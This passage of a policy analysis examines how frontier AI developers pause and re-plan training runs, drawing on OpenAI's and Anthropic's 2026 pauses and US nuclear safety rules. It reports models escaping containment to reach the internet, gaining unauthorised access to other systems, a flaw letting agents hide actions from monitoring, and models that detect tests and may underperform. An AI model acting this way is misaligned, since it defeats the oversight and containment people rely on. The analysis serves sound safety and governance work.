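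Under the code, companies should also keep a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that underestimate what the model can do, both of which correspond to terms in the margin formula. The code gives no number for the margin or for the distance between tests, so a company could propose tenfold steps and argue that they are enough. Signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This makes a trigger point work partly like a hold point, but the company is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

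OpenAI's current rules combine capability triggers, such as the Sol-level threshold for monitoring RL training, with limits on each stage. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra and for all other cyber-related work. In September, it called for safety documentation and provided guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, but it was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. It published its stage-by-stage controls in November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, 2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access, and that the system automatically stops the work if monitoring shows that a model has got online.

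### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work several times between July and October 2026. This is the best public evidence on whether a leading company can pause a training run in practice.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the work.

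OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It wanted to learn from smaller training runs and tests how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and to have more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Many other jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

The September halt was broader. After a research model got through a gap in network filtering on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI made resuming conditional on further attempts to break the system and confirmation that it had closed the gap.

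| What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before resuming | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July: frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | Safer code execution and a check of each job | At different times |
| August: RL training on the latest models intended for release | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| From August: the largest planned RL run | Results from smaller runs, tested safeguards, more evidence of alignment | No reported date |
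| September: training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming | 1 October |

Only part of this fits the definition of a hold point. The July, August and September pauses followed incidents or worrying test results, so OpenAI had not fixed those stops in advance. The hold on the largest run comes closer, because OpenAI imposed it before that run began and used smaller runs as intermediate steps. But OpenAI did not publish the scores or behaviour it would require before lifting the hold, so an outsider cannot tell whether the evidence changed the decision.

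Small runs also give only limited evidence about a much larger one, because two RL curves can look nearly identical early on and end far apart. Those curves describe capability, and no comparably tested law predicts whether a model that stays within its limits in a small RL run will still do so in a large one.

The October restart gives better evidence of what a pause can achieve. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated.

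Even after the July breach, OpenAI had left some connections open for measurements, logging and identity checks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and resumed training. It is keeping the ban on internet access until it judges its safeguards good enough. Internal use of the frontier models resumed on the same day as RL training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

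The published conditions for that restart all concerned containment. None required OpenAI to show what the models could do, or how much more capable they would become before the next stop. This was a sensible response to a containment failure, but it means the September halt tested only part of what a hold point is for.

Outside checks were limited too. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described several new weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

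Neither Reuters nor 凤凰网 reported whether the largest planned run was among the training that resumed. OpenAI will not restart the run it stopped on 20 September. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a new run with more alignment training will replace it.

### Stopping a run when the order comes

Events in September also showed how the power to stop can fail. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and 北京商报 reports that human reviewers received the alert three minutes later.

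Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports a failed kill switch. If the alert had top priority, the run continued for about two hours past OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing the work.

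OpenAI has since required research systems to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. That is about 260 times faster than the two and a half hours in September. The limit excludes the time needed to detect a problem through monitoring and decide to order a stop. A developer can test this part of the system before a run by ordering stops at random and timing them, without forecasting the model's abilities.

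The failure happened between hold points, during ordinary training. A hold point limits how far capability can grow before somebody examines the model, but the model may already be able to do damage by then. The developer therefore has to choose controls for each stretch of the run that would suffice for the strongest model it could plausibly produce by the next hold point, including the safety margin.

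### Jumps between stops and abilities nobody tests

The spacing calculation assumes a steady rise, so it fails if a capability jumps between two stops. In the small open models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, simple skills appeared within 1,000 training steps, a much shorter interval than a fourfold increase in compute. Nobody has observed a broad hacking ability appear that fast. If one did, more frequent stops would reveal it sooner. With stops every four weeks, a jump at a random moment goes undetected for two weeks on average, and with weekly stops for about three and a half days. Strict isolation between stops matters most in this case because it works even when the forecast was wrong.

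Hold points can't catch an ability that nobody tests for. Fermi's team knew which reaction it was approaching, and one kind of detector was enough. AI testers need separate measures for hacking, biology and loss of control, and their list may leave out other dangers. Experts may find some of these through open-ended testing. A developer can also stop when a general measure such as pretraining loss moves further than predicted, which at least gives the experts a reason to look.

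Tests can also understate abilities that are on the list. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, so reassuring results are weaker evidence than alarming ones. The example's 5 points for later elicitation allow only for incomplete testing, and nobody knows how many points to add for a model that deliberately underperforms.

### The cost of waiting

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in dollars or weeks. Its only figure was a 20% overhead for monitoring, which is a share of the compute that the monitored models use to produce their output and varies a good deal between jobs. In August, Sam Altman still expected a new model soon but said the slowdown would affect later releases, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business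 outlet Yicai.

OpenAI accepted these delays while under financial pressure. Its revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the second quarter, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed. A company in that position has a strong incentive to keep its stops short. 刘 reports that some commentators also suspected a laboratory could blame safety for a delay when a run was going badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason. Publishing the planned stops before the run would help with both problems.

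Anthropic, a rival, had also paused some of its training by 2 September, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). 北京商报 adds that it froze the configuration of some frontier RL environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. This is weak evidence about what a company would do if only its competitor had a reason to stop, because both companies had recently had incidents of their own.

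If developers are commercially unwilling to wait, government pressure may not be enough to make them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. The August and September pauses in RL training each lasted about two weeks or less. The largest run stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI gave no end date for some other work it had stopped. No leading developer has publicly shown that it will accept a schedule of six two-week stops in one run.

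## Re-planning a run after it has begun

A hold point is worth the delay only if its results can change what happens next. If a checkpoint scores far above its forecast, or the model does something the safety plan assumed it couldn't, the developer has to revise the hazard grade, the controls or the training recipe partway through the run. A wrong first grade matters much less if developers can correct it before it does damage, but the objection to grading in advance assumes that the first grade is final.

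### The choices at a hold point

Suppose a developer has spent $150 million of a $250 million compute budget when a checkpoint turns out to be much better at hacking than forecast. The developer has several options and can combine some of them:

| Decision | Extra cost | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | None | All of it, under controls meant for a weaker model |
| Continue under a higher grade | Up to $20 million if monitoring adds 20%, plus time to move to safer machines | Copies stolen earlier, and a model that keeps getting stronger |
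| Take away tools | Little compute, but the model can't practise tasks that need them | The skill stays in the weights |
| Drop data from the rest of the run | Little, unless the data also taught something useful | Whatever the model has already learned |
| Change the rewards | Trial runs and engineering time | The full capability, and possibly hidden misbehaviour |
| Return to the checkpoint at $100 million | $50 million of discarded compute | The same recipe may produce the ability again |
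| End the run and start afresh | $150 million of discarded compute | The stored weights, until someone deletes them |

A developer can reasonably continue a run unchanged when the surprise has no bearing on the controls, as with an unexpectedly good chess score. If hacking ability jumps, the developer should at least consider a higher grade. In August 2026, after deciding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI raised its controls by extending monitoring beyond RL training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools.

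Changing the rewards addresses bad behaviour more than unexpected skill. OpenAI's changes that summer included reward models that better detected unsafe actions, and training to make models more honest about what they had done. But better rewards may not be enough. In its report on the model that reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI wrote that the reward signal "already correctly penalized this behavior" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *What Would It Take to Restart?*). The model had tried to escape despite that penalty. OpenAI chose to abandon the run and begin another.

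Going back to an earlier checkpoint reduces the hazard less than it seems to. In the Pythia experiments, the checkpoint just before a skill appeared already had nearly everything the skill required. A developer who goes back therefore also has to change the training recipe, and either delete the later checkpoint or guard it under the higher grade.

The developer cannot recover the $150 million whether it continues the run or stops it. The relevant cost is that of getting an equally useful model by a safer route, which may be lower because the team has learned from the first attempt. A manager who treats the money already spent as a reason to continue will stop too few runs.

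### The nuclear rule for unexpected facts

The U.S. Department of Energy has a formal procedure for revising a safety judgement after work has begun. Before a nuclear facility operates, the contractor that runs it writes an analysis of possible accidents and the controls against them, and the department approves the analysis. The contractor can then make changes without the department's permission, as long as they stay within that analysis. A change or discovery that may fall outside it raises an "unreviewed safety question".

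10 CFR 830.203 has four triggers, which FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces. Three are plans to change the facility, change its procedures, or run a test or experiment that the analysis doesn't describe. The fourth is a sign that the analysis may be inadequate.

For a planned change, the contractor checks whether it could make a known accident or equipment failure more likely or more harmful, or create a new kind of accident or failure. The word "could" sets a low bar. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) gives the example of moving a drinking-water pipe so that it runs above the controls for safety motors, where it would affect nuclear safety only if it leaked. One person prepares the answer, and another who had no part in the proposal reviews it. A yes doesn't mean the change is unsafe,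 but the contractor then needs the department's approval before going ahead.

When the trigger is an unexpected fact, the steps are:

1. The contractor checks whether the information is credible. The guide allows up to seven days, but if the problem is obvious, the contractor must act at once.
2. The contractor puts the facility in a safe condition and notifies the department.
3. Within another seven days, the contractor determines whether the situation involves an unreviewed safety question, and reports the result either way.
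4. The contractor submits an evaluation of the situation before lifting any of the restrictions. If there is an unreviewed safety question, the evaluation should take no more than 30 days, and the department has to approve it.
5. If the problem will take longer to fix and there is a strong reason to keep operating, the contractor can apply for a temporary permission, the "justification for continued operation". It comes with extra controls and a defined end, and should last no more than 12 months.

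The time limits are guidance, but the duties to make the facility safe, notify the department and submit the evaluation are law. Work can't simply continue under the old analysis, because the department allowed the work on the basis of that analysis. If the analysis describes three pumps and the building has two, nobody knows whether the department would have approved the real facility. A *potential* inadequacy is enough for the contractor to impose restrictions, even if it hasn't established that two pumps are too few.

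Contractors can't use the temporary permission for planned work or to get around the department's refusal of a change. They also can't skip steps at less hazardous sites, although the department allows lighter treatment for smaller hazards elsewhere in its nuclear safety rules. Requiring every step is sensible, because the new fact may be evidence that the facility's low hazard category was a mistake.

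The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) revised the process after seventeen years of use, partly to make operations more efficient.

### What carries over to a training run

The triggers apply well to training runs. A new tool, a new source of data or a different reward counts as a change to the facility or its procedures. A hacking test against an unfamiliar target counts as an experiment that the analysis doesn't describe. In each case, reviewers have to decide whether the old safety argument still covers the work, which is easier than forecasting what the finished model will be able to do.

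In September, the run's automatic shutdown failed, which led, in OpenAI's words as Zinner quotes them, "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The nuclear rule would have settled the question. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so the first confirmed connection undermined it. Under the rule, that alone would have required OpenAI to put the run in a safe condition, whether or not the model had done any harm.

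OpenAI's later review of its logs showed that the safety case relied on weaker monitoring than its writers believed. The monitor had rated some other internet requests as less serious because they returned nothing useful, even though the replies proved that the model had got online. A second detector, designed to catch unusual traffic, had settings that excluded the environment where the run took place.

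A training run is in one respect easier to make safe than a nuclear facility. Radioactive material keeps decaying when work stops, but a stored model does nothing. Once the developer has halted the run and locked down the weights, the main remaining danger is theft. Developers therefore have a reason to pause first and investigate afterwards. A nuclear contractor is allowed seven days to check a report, which would be far too long to leave an agent running with live tools.

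A harder problem is that training changes the model constantly. If every update to the weights counted as a change to the facility, reviewers would face thousands of safety questions a day. The safety case would need to set limits within which the run may continue, such as a hacking score below 60, a fixed list of tools and no internet access. Anything outside those limits would trigger a review. Setting them requires a forecast, but only up to the next hold point.

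The list of possible nuclear accidents is also more complete than the list for frontier models. Analysts know most of the ways that plutonium can hurt people, so they can recognise a new kind of accident. With a frontier model, the finding would depend on the reviewer, because an honest one might find something new at every hold point and a lax one never would.

A contractor that runs a nuclear facility for the government answers to the agency that approved its original safety analysis. The biggest difference for US AI developers is that they have no equivalent agency. When a developer finds a flaw in its safety case, no outside body has approved that case or has to approve the fix.

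### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the escape, OpenAI published guidelines that reproduce part of the nuclear process inside the company. They call for structured safety documentation before a frontier RL run starts or continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, covers the guidelines.

The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks that let a model earn a reward by cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Containment requires several layers of isolation, repeated attempts to break them, and records that nobody can alter of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. The monitoring should catch the known kinds of misbehaviour.

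A team member then looks for flaws in the argument, separately assesses the risk, and writes a dissent, to which the people training the model must reply. The case next goes to senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Individual vetoes help when reviewers judge independently. Suppose a run ought to stop, and each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of seeing that and objecting. If one objection is enough, the run stops 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If stopping requires a majority, it stops only 22% of the time. But colleagues who read the same document and work towards the same launch date are unlikely to judge independently, so the real benefit is smaller.

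A training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs immediately if new information, such as the discovery of a software flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

The automatic pause would probably not have helped in September, because a person started reviewing the alert within three minutes. The model still kept running. The duty to stop when the safety case breaks down would have applied, and it is the closest match to the nuclear rule, but it depends on somebody recognising that an assumption has failed and having the authority to act. OpenAI makes a senior leader directly responsible for each safety case and counts safety in performance reviews, but that leader presumably also gets credit for finishing the model.

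OpenAI's guidelines say that after a serious incident, researchers should experiment with the training to find the cause, and staff can request the original records. The company also promises to publish its findings and to notify outsiders affected by the incident as soon as possible. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

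OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because emergent complexity at each new level of capability makes rigour hard to achieve. That reason is close to the objection to grading training runs in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. During training, both the system and its context keep changing. An incomplete case can still be useful if it states its assumptions clearly enough for people to notice when one fails.

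### Anthropic's reviews and its pause policy

Anthropic has relied more on periodic reports than on a case for each run. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers unreleased models. The section on misalignment reads much like a safety case, with a chain of numbered claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour that Anthropic has missed. The report also describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model.

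That review comes at a useful moment, but it can't catch harm during training. At that stage Anthropic's monitoring works offline, with software examining the records afterwards, so Anthropic relies on the sandbox to block dangerous actions as they happen. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests after somebody mistakenly left them with an internet connection.

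On 14 August, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause. By 1 September, Anthropic had also paused some training (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). This doesn't strictly contradict the August conclusion, which depended on the safeguards being in place, but it illustrates that a conditional conclusion is of little use unless someone keeps checking the condition.

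In May 2025, Anthropic began to deploy models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, so they were off when the company issued its first Risk Report in February 2026. At a U.S. Department of Energy nuclear facility, a similar mismatch between the documented safeguards and the actual ones would have obliged the contractor operating the facility to make it safe and notify the department.

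Anthropic does deserve credit for disclosing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi found some of the August disclosures alarming but thought moderately better of the company because it had no obligation to reveal them.

Outside review of the August report was slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. A warning that late can improve the next report, but it comes long after the developer has decided whether to continue.

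The terms of such reviews also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much more private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

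Anthropic's original scaling policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it would like the law to require of everyone.

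According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic favours a way for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, and argues that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less. Critics think this argument excuses the company too easily. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

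Both sides have a point, but Anthropic's argument justifies dropping the commitment better for harm after release than for harm during training. A pause by one company may only change which company eventually releases a model that helps terrorists. But if Anthropic pauses, it can prevent its own model from breaking out of its sandbox, whatever its rivals do. The incidents of 2026 were nearly all of this second kind.

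### Whether a company will decide to stop

The main objection to re-planning is that a developer in a race will always find a reason to continue. The break-even calculation for strict controls also applies to a pause. If a pause would cost $500 million and prevent half of a possible $100 billion of harm, it benefits society when the chance of that harm is above 1%. For a developer that expects to pay for only $5 billion of the harm, the threshold is 20%. Between 1% and 20%, the developer gains by continuing at everyone else's expense. If a rival would cause half of the preventable harm anyway, the thresholds double to 2% and 40%.

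A company that re-plans a run can also relax the standard instead of raising the controls. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between February and 8 July 2026, so a run that began in winter could finish under quite different rules. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Some revisions were surely improvements, since the early thresholds were rough guesses, but outsiders can't easily tell those from revisions that just made the standard easier for the company to meet.

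In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change publicly.

The events of 2026 don't support the most cynical version of the objection. OpenAI stopped its RL training more than once, at a time of heavy losses, and discarded a run it could have patched and resumed. In December it again said its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic also temporarily halted some RL work, as Nolan reported.

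However, both companies acted after agents had got into other people's systems, with journalists and governments watching. A hold point has to work when nothing has gone wrong yet and the only evidence is an awkward test score known to a few employees. The closest example is the preliminary result for Astra, which contributed to OpenAI's August pause, but that pause came after the Hugging Face breach. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

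A developer can make the biased choice harder by reversing the default. Under the nuclear rule, restrictions stay until somebody has justified lifting them. A training plan could likewise state that a score outside the forecast range halts the run, and that continuing requires a written justification, a fixed limit on further compute and an expiry date. If the developer published the plan before the run, outsiders could later check whether the developer followed it. These measures only help if the company can't rewrite the plan whenever it becomes inconvenient.

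### Outside checks on the decision

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a check that the developer could not rewrite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside the companies. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

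This plan, which has not become law, comes closest to giving AI developers an equivalent of the Department of Energy. The evaluators matter as much as the power to block, because officials who learn of a surprising result sixteen weeks late can't stop the run that produced it. The proposed wait falls between models, so it would do little about a jump in capabilities during a run. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is fair for any law that only the richest developers can afford to obey. It has less force against a power to halt a particular run at a leading company, since Anthropic would be among the first companies affected.

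The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

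Auditors are good at finding the kind of error that affected both companies in 2026, such as a detector that ignores the wrong environment or a filter someone forgot to switch on. They can also check whether a written dissent exists and whether anyone answered it. But auditors normally examine whether a company followed its process, and they have no power to stop a run. Even Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who regards containment failures as ordinary engineering problems, welcomes outside auditors. For Zinner, the unresolved issue is whether auditors will see the evidence before a laboratory decides to restart.

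The European Commission's legal powers mostly concern the market. At OpenAI's second-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $0.8 billion. A company that expected to lose $5 billion from a two-month delay would rather pay the fine, though losing access to the European market could cost far more. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission can act only once a model reaches the market, after the developer has made every decision about its training.
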